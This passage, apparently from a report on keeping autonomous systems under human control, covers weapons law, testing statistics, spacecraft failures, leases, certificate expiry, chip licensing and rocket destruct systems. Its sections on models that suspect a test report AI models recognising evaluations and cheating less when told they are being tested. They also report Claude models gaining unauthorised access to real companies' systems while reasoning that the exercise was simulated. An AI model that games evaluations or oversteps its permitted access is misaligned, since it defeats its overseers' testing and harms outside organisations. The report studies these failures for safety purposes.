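With p at 5%, the time limit would be about 37 hours if one such change happens a month on average, 31 minutes if one happens every ten hours, and about three minutes if one happens every hour. The law contains no figure like 5%, and nobody can measure h with much confidence in a war. But the calculation shows why the same munition could be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a town. If the weapon needs twenty minutes to find its target and the limit is three, the commander cannot honestly set parameters that meet the limit, and may not launch it.

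The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, prohibits using a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. The draft describes these systems as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts as one if a person set the parameters of the target.

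In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws a similar line from experience as an Army Ranger. Ramos argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in structured airspace or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground depends too much on judging what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Ramos's own story also shows that people with a command link will call off an attack only if they learn that something is wrong. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos had working radios, air support and snipers watching through scopes, but still authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

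Makers could automate a version of the duty, such as a routine that aborts the dive when the camera detects people near the target. A commander could then lawfully use the weapon in more places. The duty would not transfer to the weapon, since the UN draft affirms that the laws of war bind states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. The routine is another precaution taken before launch, and the commander's forecast has to include how often it fails.

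Moving the duty to before launch may also make it harder to enforce. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once jamming begins, only what people did before launch matters for their liability, and that investigators may never learn what the drone detected. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a court is unlikely to convict a commander whose weapon killed someone unforeseeably while out of contact. This problem affects the prosecution of individuals more than the responsibility of governments, which remain responsible for their weapons under the UN draft. Commanders could reduce the problem by recording the limits they chose and why.

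### From a time limit to a time and an area

The US Department of Defense has required limits of this kind since 2012, when it issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. That version required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe "consistent with commander and operator intentions" and, if they could not, to terminate the engagement or seek further operator input. The 2023 version kept both requirements and extended the first to cover geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

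Neither version sets a limit in minutes or square kilometres, and a single figure would make little sense for weapons as different as a torpedo and a drone. The commander sets the limits, so their quality depends on the commander's care. A weapon that has lost its link can no longer request input from its operator, so it has to be able to terminate the engagement by itself. Even then, it may still be in the air with a live warhead.

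Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned vehicle could skip senior review only if it was designed so that, after losing communications, it could not select targets that no authorised person had chosen. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version omits that condition and exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously. Under either version, designers who want a drone to start choosing its own targets when jammed ordinarily need senior approval first.

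Another change in 2023 requires reviewers to verify, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operation. This protects people from weapons launched after the correction, but is of less use for weapons already in flight. Both versions exclude mines, which can wait for a target longer than almost any other weapon.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum does not say what should happen to the limits on time and area, but it requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes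 of a system" and to correct it as needed. Under a literal reading, a drone fails that test while it is jammed, so the new directive would have to explain whether limits set before launch are enough.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition of an autonomous weapon, one that includes the software that combines sensor data and decides what to strike. Such software could run on a distant server and choose the area and target type before launch. The drone would then stay within its limits even though no person had made the judgement those limits are supposed to reflect.

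### The UN draft

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that take decisions by consensus. Its text of 18 December 2025 records provisional agreement, on the understanding that nothing is settled until everything is. Part III, paragraph 7 lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
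- Those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate it in a timely manner, "and/or" it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
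- It operates within a defined perimeter and is restricted to military objects.

The second measure includes all four limits given to the loitering munition. The third protects those limits, because a geographic limit is of little use if the software can change it. But a weapon that learns in flight could come to classify more things as tanks without changing its geographic limit, and the draft does not settle whether that would be a significant change to its parameters.

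Because the fourth measure says "and/or", a state could follow it with either a remote switch or a self-destruct mechanism, so it allows weapons that cannot be recalled. Self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. If the Russian operators had followed the last measure in July, they would have needed a reason to treat the propane tanks at a gas station as military. The whole list is worded as "should", so a state could leave out any measure and still claim to comply. The ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited is the stronger protection on paper because it is worded as a prohibition.

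In 2026, the group's chair circulated a first draft of the final report on 7 July and a revised draft at the last session, according to a United Nations transcript. In comments on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) supported the prohibitions and warned states not to narrow the definition of the weapons. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye took a different position in the same forum, stating that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing after the group had finished, found that the report covered human control before and during deployment but left a gap for weapons operating where nobody can observe them.

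### Two more years of talks

States had to decide at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 whether to turn this work into a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a group of seven countries wanted a draft protocol in 2027, and that Peru's ambassador proposed giving the talks until 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules at the conference, according to Jurist. They argued that existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

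The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law governs these weapons, and some formal meetings had to be cancelled because it objected to the rules of procedure. Any one of these states could block a treaty mandate because decisions required consensus.

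The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process outside the convention, where no single government could block it.

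## Finding faults before release

A commander who sends out five loitering munitions needs to know before launch how often their software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Makers therefore test agents before release, while they can still correct the faults they find. How much a successful test proves depends on the number of trials, how varied they are, and how closely they match the conditions the agent will meet.

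### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose an agent fails any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen n passes and no failures can ask how large p could be before such a result becomes implausible. If they draw the line at a 5% chance, the largest plausible p satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

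p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time, or about 1% after 300 trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. If the makers then repair the fault, they have a slightly different agent, and strictly they should restart the count.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a fault that strikes once in 1,000 trials |
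|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 97% |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 74% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 5% |

In the earlier example of a gain of 10 against a loss of 500, release breaks even when about 2% of cases are bad. The makers would need about 150 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below that. An AI model that answers a million requests a day needs far more testing. A failure rate of one in 100,000 would still mean ten failures a day, and testers would need 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate was no higher.

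The rule covers only conditions like those in the trials. Let u be the share of situations after release that are unlike anything the makers tested. The agent might fail in every one of them, so the makers can claim only that its overall failure rate is below about

(1 − u)(3/n) + u.

With 300 clean trials and u at 5%, the limit is about 6%. A million more trials of the same kind would lower it only to 5%.

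### Repeating a trial and varying it

Trials also have to be independent, and repeated ones often aren't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, a starting question and three close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would get all sixteen answers right if it answered every question in a family four times.

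The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen tries in a family had to be right. The stricter measure also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and gave sixteen right answers in a row to the same question 92.4% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, the second figure would have been 70%. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time, so asking it the same question again revealed little.

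Changing the question revealed more faults than repeating it. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually failed just one question and got the other three right on every try. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. They got it wrong on 78 of 108 tries, but failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore run 300 different situations rather than 300 repeats, though even then, passing three near-identical cases does not show that an agent will pass a fourth.

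These scores don't show how often the models err in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed. Individual people also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the starting questions right. But 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which longer reasoning did little to reduce. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon raised its whole-family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If an agent must act on what a camera shows, its makers cannot count on longer reasoning to make it dependable.

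### Mars Polar Lander

Engineers cannot land a space probe 300 times to measure how often it crashes, so they test its parts and rehearse its sequence of operations. This means they have to think of the right test conditions in advance. NASA lost Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because of a fault that one good rehearsal would have revealed.

The lander's computer had to manage the five-and-a-half-minute descent without help. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, described how the landing probably failed. Sensors were supposed to detect touchdown so that the computer could shut off the engines, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded in the air. Engineers knew about this signal and required the software to ignore such events. But the written requirement did not describe them specifically, and the programmers did not account for them properly. The software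 began to use the sensor data at a height of 40 metres. If it had already stored a false touchdown, it would have shut off the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at 22 metres per second, or about 50 miles per hour.

Engineers missed several chances to catch the fault. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans required checking that brief false signals would be harmless. Engineers ran a full test of the leg deployment, but SpaceRef reported that the sensors were wired incorrectly, so the test did not expose the problem. The engineers corrected the wiring but never repeated the full test. The false signals appeared in tests in early 2000, after the loss. NASA concluded that engineers should repeat a test whenever they correct a defect in it or revise the hardware or software,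 unless they have a clear reason not to.

Early engine shutdown is only the most probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists others that the review board considered plausible, including loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design. The lander sent no telemetry, or status data, during its descent, a project decision that JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) discusses. With telemetry, the makers of the next lander could have learned what to fix, though it would not have saved this one, since only seconds separated the shutdown from the impact.

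### Huygens

The European Space Agency (ESA) built the Huygens probe to descend once through the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon. NASA's Cassini spacecraft carried it there and was to receive its measurements during the descent and relay them to Earth. Like the lander, Huygens left Earth with a fault that its makers had missed because they had not tested under the right conditions.

Cassini and Huygens would be moving quickly relative to each other during the descent, which would shift the frequency of the radio signal between them, just as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. ESA explained that this Doppler shift put the data signal outside the range that the receiver could follow. The link could lose up to 10 decibels more than the mission had allowed for, which means nine-tenths of the signal's power. Without a correction, the mission would have lost 80% to 90%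 of its data. The engineers who checked the link before launch had not singled out the Doppler shift for testing, according to NASA's *Test Telecommunications Links End-to-End, and Don't Forget the Doppler* (2004).

An engineer named Smeds pressed for a test in flight and, according to ESA's *Modest hero sparks team response*, found that the team already had almost everything it needed. The mission committee approved the procedure after Smeds submitted it a second time, six months later. The team ran the test in February 2000, using the Doppler shift expected at Titan. The carrier, the steady radio wave that carries the data, came through as expected but the data did not, so a test that checked only whether a signal arrived would have missed the fault.

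An investigation team worked from March to October 2000 to confirm and define the problem. An independent board appointed by ESA (2000) presented its findings on 20 December, and a joint ESA and NASA task force began work in January 2001 on ways to recover the mission. Nobody could replace the receiver, which was already on its way to Saturn. But the Doppler shift depends on how fast the two craft approach each other, so engineers could reduce it by changing Cassini's course. They recovered the mission, and Huygens landed in January 2005.

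Each fault would probably have appeared in the first test under the right conditions, but no number of tests without them would have exposed it. Huygens' engineers had a second chance because they could try the radio link years before they needed it and could still command another part of the system. The lander could land only once, but engineers might still have caught its fault by repeating the leg test on the ground while it was on its way to Mars, in time to send it corrected software.

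### Models that suspect a test

Unlike Huygens' receiver, an AI model might change its behaviour because it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise an evaluation could appear harmless in tests and then act differently in use.

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, research by three organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, has shown that leading models can already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so this affects models that nobody can recall.

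The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release and describes its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技.

The rule of three could mislead testers if a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects one in 96% of runs. Of 300 clean runs, only about 12 would then be evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 22%. Testers would need about 7,500 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1%. This is close to a worst case, because a model may consider the possibility of a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

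Outsiders know less about how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its own tests of the model. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

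Testers may underestimate how often a model cheats if the model recognises the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into taking a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, testers whose model recognised the test would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of nearly five.

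### When a simulation was real

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In July Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points within the most serious incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence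 was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. An internal research model did stop when it worked out that the systems were real, but carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise.

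Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of anything this severe. The company had never run an exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, so two runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. As with the lander's legs, the fault was easy to find under the right conditions. Yet the four incidents comprised only seven runs, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Several thousand transcripts drawn at random from that collection would almost certainly have included none of the seven.

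Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30% of runs in the replica. They did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figure implies for real systems.

Testers therefore can't assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test and adjust their results accordingly. They also can't safely excuse bad behaviour because the model took its surroundings for a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a separate incident in AISI's own tests. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even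 when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings. Evaluators could then look for suspicion that a model has but does not express, or alter its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. A developer can give evaluators this access before it publishes a model's weights. At that stage, it also needs to test the altered versions that other people might make.

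A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can come closest to the Huygens test by hosting the model for a period first. Like the radio test, this period has to include the conditions that matter. In the search that found the seven runs, Anthropic's monitoring covered only its own exercises, and ordinary customers may go months without creating a situation like the one that exposed Mythos 5.

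## Permission that lapses unless it is renewed

Testing before release never finds every fault, so makers may want a way to withdraw an agent's permission later. They can build the agent to continue unless somebody tells it to stop, or to stop unless somebody tells it to continue. Either design lets them end the task while the command link works, but if the link fails, the first agent keeps going and the second stops.

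| When the link fails | Continue unless told to stop | Stop unless told to continue |
|---|---|---|
| The makers want the agent to go on | It goes on | It stops wrongly once its permission runs out |
| The makers want it to stop | It goes on wrongly | It stops once its permission runs out |
| An enemy is jamming the link | The enemy can keep it going | The enemy can make it stop |

### Bombers, missiles and locks

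During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers towards the Soviet Union on an uncertain warning of attack. Under an arrangement known as positive control, crews had standing orders to turn back at a set point unless they received a valid coded order to go on. They would therefore return if the warning proved false or no message got through. This let commanders launch the bombers early and leave the irreversible decision until later, but they accepted that an enemy could prevent the attack by blocking the order.

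A missile needs only one order, and armed missiles carry no receiver, so any condition on their use has to apply before launch. The permissive action link enforces one such condition. It is an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. Frankel says its purpose is to separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons overseas in the 1960s. In 1990 it still had none on the thousands of nuclear weapons aboard its naval vessels, where it relied on human procedures.

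In *Right of Launch*, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) explain that for missiles in silos and submarines, staff unlock the permissive action links before they fit the warheads. Control over launch then depends on a second set of codes. When the president chooses an attack, the crews receive an unlock code and compare it with one in their safes. For a limited strike, the code works only for particular missiles and targets.

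These codes cannot withdraw the permission they give. A president who fears losing contact with commanders might send them a universal code, which unlocks every missile, so that they can respond if the war escalates. If the fighting then pauses, the crews can still launch without further authorisation until somebody changes the codes. Blair and colleagues report that changing them requires carrying new codes and equipment to every missile base and submarine. This often takes a full day at a base, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port. A naval mine that arms on a single signal would have the same weakness.

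Codes that expired after an hour would close this gap, but they would also disable the missiles during the breakdown in communications for which the president had sent the universal code. Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can offer both the flexibility needed in war and tight control over launch, and they recommend relying less on limited nuclear strikes.

### Leases in computing

A lease is permission that ends at a set time unless an authorised party renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the term for computers that share files, defining it as a contract giving "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". Workstations keep local copies of files from a central server because fetching them every time is slow, but a copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. With a ten-second lease, a workstation can use its copy for ten seconds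 without checking with the server. Anyone who wants to change the file has to wait until each leaseholder agrees or its lease runs out. A crashed workstation can therefore hold up the others for only a few seconds.

In the earlier Andrew file system, the server instead promised to notify workstations of any change. If a notification failed to arrive, a workstation could carry on using an old copy. To limit the damage, workstations checked in every ten minutes.

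Frequent renewal can add little traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, ten-second leases cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of what checking at every use would have produced. The server's total traffic was 4.5% higher than if leases had never expired.

Suppose an authority stops renewing leases of length L. If ε is the largest clock error that can build up during a lease, the agent runs on for at most

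L + ε.

A lease puts a ceiling on S, the time a stop takes to take effect in the earlier inequality N + D + S < H, even if no order can reach the agent. This limit depends on the agent's clock. A fast clock ends the lease early, which is inconvenient but safe, while a slow clock extends it and a stopped clock could extend it forever. The lease should also run from when it is issued, because otherwise any delivery delay adds to L. A 24-hour lease sent from Earth to Voyager 1, now a light-day away, would expire as it arrived.

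The price of a lease is that some agents stop when nobody wanted them to. If outages last m hours on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an outage outlasts a freshly renewed lease is

exp(−L/m).

The last column of this table imagines 1,000 agents that each lose contact once a month, for six hours on average.

| Lease | Share of outages in which it lapses | Wrongful stops a year |
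|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 37% | about 4,400 |
| 24 hours | 1.8% | about 220 |
| 72 hours | 6 in a million | about one every 14 years |

These figures assume that the agent renews its lease almost continuously while it has contact. If it renews a 24-hour lease only every 12 hours, it may begin an outage with as little as 12 hours left, and the share of outages in which the lease lapses rises from 1.8% to 5.9%. Long outages are also more common in practice than in an exponential distribution. If just one outage in a hundred lasted a week, 72-hour leases would lapse about 1,600 times as often as the table shows. A failure at the office that issues the leases could stop all 1,000 agents at once.

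Makers can choose the lease length by balancing the two kinds of error. Suppose there are a outages and b withdrawals of authority a year, a wrongful stop costs c, and each hour of unauthorised running costs k. The total cost is lowest when

L = m ln(ac/(mbk)).

The best lease is about 32 hours if outages occur monthly and last six hours on average, permission is withdrawn once in ten years, and a wrongful stop does as much harm as ten hours of unauthorised running. The best lease falls to 18 hours if unauthorised running is ten times as harmful, and to about four hours if it is a hundred times as harmful. When the fraction inside the logarithm is below 1, the best lease is zero, so the agent should stop as soon as it loses contact. Operators of AI agents can apply the same calculation to expiring credentials, which are passwords or keys that let an agent use other systems for a limited time.

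### Certificates on the web

The web has tried both stop orders and expiring permission on a very large scale. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate, a digital document from an issuer that has checked who controls the site's name. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, which works like a stop order. An unrevoked certificate remains valid until it expires.

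Revoking certificates has worked poorly. The CA/Browser Forum, the group of issuers and browser makers that sets the standards for them, lists the reasons in a 2025 rule change, *Ballot SC081v3*. Issuers must revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but they do not consistently do so. Even when they do, a browser has to check the certificate's status with a separate service, which slows down the page, and it may abandon the check after a delay. Expiry needs no such check, and the ballot calls it "incredibly reliable".

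The forum has therefore been shortening certificate lifetimes. Its first rules allowed up to 60 months, and by 2025 the limit was 398 days. It fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027, according to Hicks's *47-Day Certificates*. Under the ballot, it will reach 47 days in March 2029. All four browser makers that voted and 25 issuers supported the change, while five issuers abstained.

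The ballot also cuts how long an issuer can rely on an old check of who controls a site's name, from 398 days to 10. This matters as much as the shorter lifetime, because if issuers renewed certificates automatically without a new check, someone who had lost the right to a name could keep renewing and expiry would achieve little.

With shorter lifetimes, websites will have to renew their certificates about eight times as often as they did under the 398-day limit. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* quotes TWCA, one of the issuers that abstained, which agreed that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but considered the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic. TWCA warned that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections. Those sites would then be less secure than they were with long-lived certificates.

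The web's experience is strong evidence that stop orders fail when several parties have to act on them in time. We don't yet know how well 47-day certificates will work, and even they are slow to expire. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and revocation fails, the certificate stays usable for another 24 days on average, compared with 199 days under the old limit. Expiry is reliable here because the visitor's browser enforces it, so a thief who controls the certificate cannot extend it. An agent that enforces its own lease lacks this protection if someone else physically controls it.

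### Licences for AI chips

Several researchers have proposed leases for the specialised chips that train and run large AI models. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how one could work. When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence, which is a file with a regulator's digital signature. It verifies that the signature is genuine, that the licence is for this particular chip, and that the licence number is higher than any already used. The chip then records the number and starts counting clock cycles, the ticks that time its calculations. When it has used up the cycles it was allowed, it halts until it finds another valid licence.

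Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such licences as a pause button that governments could use even after the chips are in place.

Published model weights cannot be recalled, but with licences of this kind a regulator could stop licensed chips from running the copies. This would be crude, because Petrie's design switches off the whole chip whatever it is running. People could also still run the model on chips that need no licence.

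This scheme limits how long a chip can run after permission is withdrawn less strictly than an ordinary lease does. The licence covers a number of cycles, not hours, so an owner can leave a chip idle and use its licence months later. Owners could also stockpile licences and run for the combined total. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

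Memory may also limit how short the licences can be. To prevent reuse, the chip could record each licence in a permanent memory that nobody can reset, but Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each licence took one bit and 100 were free, weekly licences would fill the memory in less than two years. A chip meant to work for five years would need licences lasting more than two and a half weeks.

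Tampering is a more serious problem. Owners might interfere with the meter, disable the part that halts the chip, or load older software without a licence check. Petrie argues that existing security features could block the simpler attacks, and that physical attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) warns that commercial versions of these features are generally not built to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection.

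*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites a system already in use, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions. Intel On Demand shows that manufacturers can build a licence system, but not that it would withstand a government determined to break it.

If the regulator's office failed, every chip would eventually halt, including those doing legitimate work. Petrie would let chips store several licences to avoid interruptions, but each spare licence lets a chip run longer after the regulator withdraws permission.

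Whoever issues the licences could also abuse the system by refusing to renew a rival's, which would shut down the rival's computers. O'Gara and colleagues warn about giving regulators too much power over chips and too much information about their use. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, mainly to guard against a stolen signing key. If there are three regulators and all must sign, a thief needs three keys, but any one regulator can halt every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring only two signatures prevents this, but a thief then needs only two keys.

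In the United States, the debate in 2026 was mostly about tracking chips rather than licensing them. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling chips to China, would require exporters to have some way of showing whether their chips have been diverted, such as inspections or location signals. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November it was being negotiated as part of the annual defence bill, with the final text expected in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

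Supporters of the Chip Security Act have distanced it from remote shutdown. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause would prevent the government from using the act to require licences that halt chips, but would not stop manufacturers from offering them. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes another provision, which would have the Commerce Department assess whether further mechanisms are needed, possibly including a kill switch.

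Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, publicly opposes kill switches and back doors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes this partly to fear of losing overseas customers' trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called even the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet those requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Tracking would help officials find a smuggled chip, but they could not stop it remotely without a licence or some other shutdown mechanism.

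## Remote stop commands and why some systems go without them

A chip with a weekly licence can run for days after a regulator withdraws permission. A remote stop command can act within seconds, but it has to reach the agent, and unauthorised people must not be able to send it. The US Air Force fits such commands to its test missiles but not to its armed ones. It knew the technology equally well in both cases, and chose differently because what it stood to lose was different.

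### Destroying a rocket that strays

A large rocket carries hundreds of tonnes of propellant, and a guidance fault can send it towards a town. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, allows an American company to launch only if it expects at most one public casualty per 10,000 such launches. It usually also requires a way to end the flight early if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average.

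In the traditional arrangement, staff on the ground follow the rocket by radar, cameras and its own radio data. An older, more detailed set of rules, beginning with the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 417.301*, called for at least two independent sources of position data, one of them separate from the rocket's guidance system. A faulty guidance system may show the rocket on course when it is not. In July 2011, according to O'Callaghan, a journalist who covers spaceflight, officers at Vandenberg destroyed an unarmed Minuteman that had headed east over land instead of west over the Pacific. Two parts of its guidance system gave conflicting readings of its direction.

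Before a launch, analysts draw limit lines on a map. During the flight, a computer continuously calculates where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. If that point crosses a line, a safety officer sends the destruct command, and explosive charges tear the rocket open.

The lines have to leave room for falling debris and for every delay before the thrust ends. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), a guide from the American launch regulator, explains that an abort should never increase the risk. If the wreckage would land on a town, the officer should let the rocket fly on until the wreckage would land somewhere safer. Some lines are conditional, and a rocket may cross them on its way over a continent only if measurements such as its acceleration and tank pressures are within the expected ranges.

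Officers also need a rule for when all tracking data disappear. A countdown begins, and if the data haven't returned when it ends, the officer ends the flight. Analysts set the countdown's length beforehand, for example as the shortest time in which the rocket could reach a limit line. In effect, the rocket flies on a lease that fresh data renew, and the lease can lapse when nothing is wrong with the rocket. In May 2017 a safety officer ended the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, because contact had failed. The company later traced the failure to a programming error in ground equipment.

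Where a failure could do the most harm, current rules require a reliability of 0.999, at 95% confidence, for the part of the stop system on the rocket and separately for any part on the ground. If each part only just met the standard, about one stop in 500 would fail. Engineers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate 0.999 directly, according to the rule of three. They cannot destroy that many rockets in testing, so they rely on analysis, backup parts and component tests.

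The older rules were far stricter about false commands. The chance of the ground equipment sending an unintended command during a flight had to be below one in 10 million. The rules also required that, when operators switched transmitters, any break in the signal be too short for an unauthorised transmitter to capture the rocket's receiver. But these limits applied to the equipment, so they could not prevent an officer from acting on bad information, as happened with the Electron.

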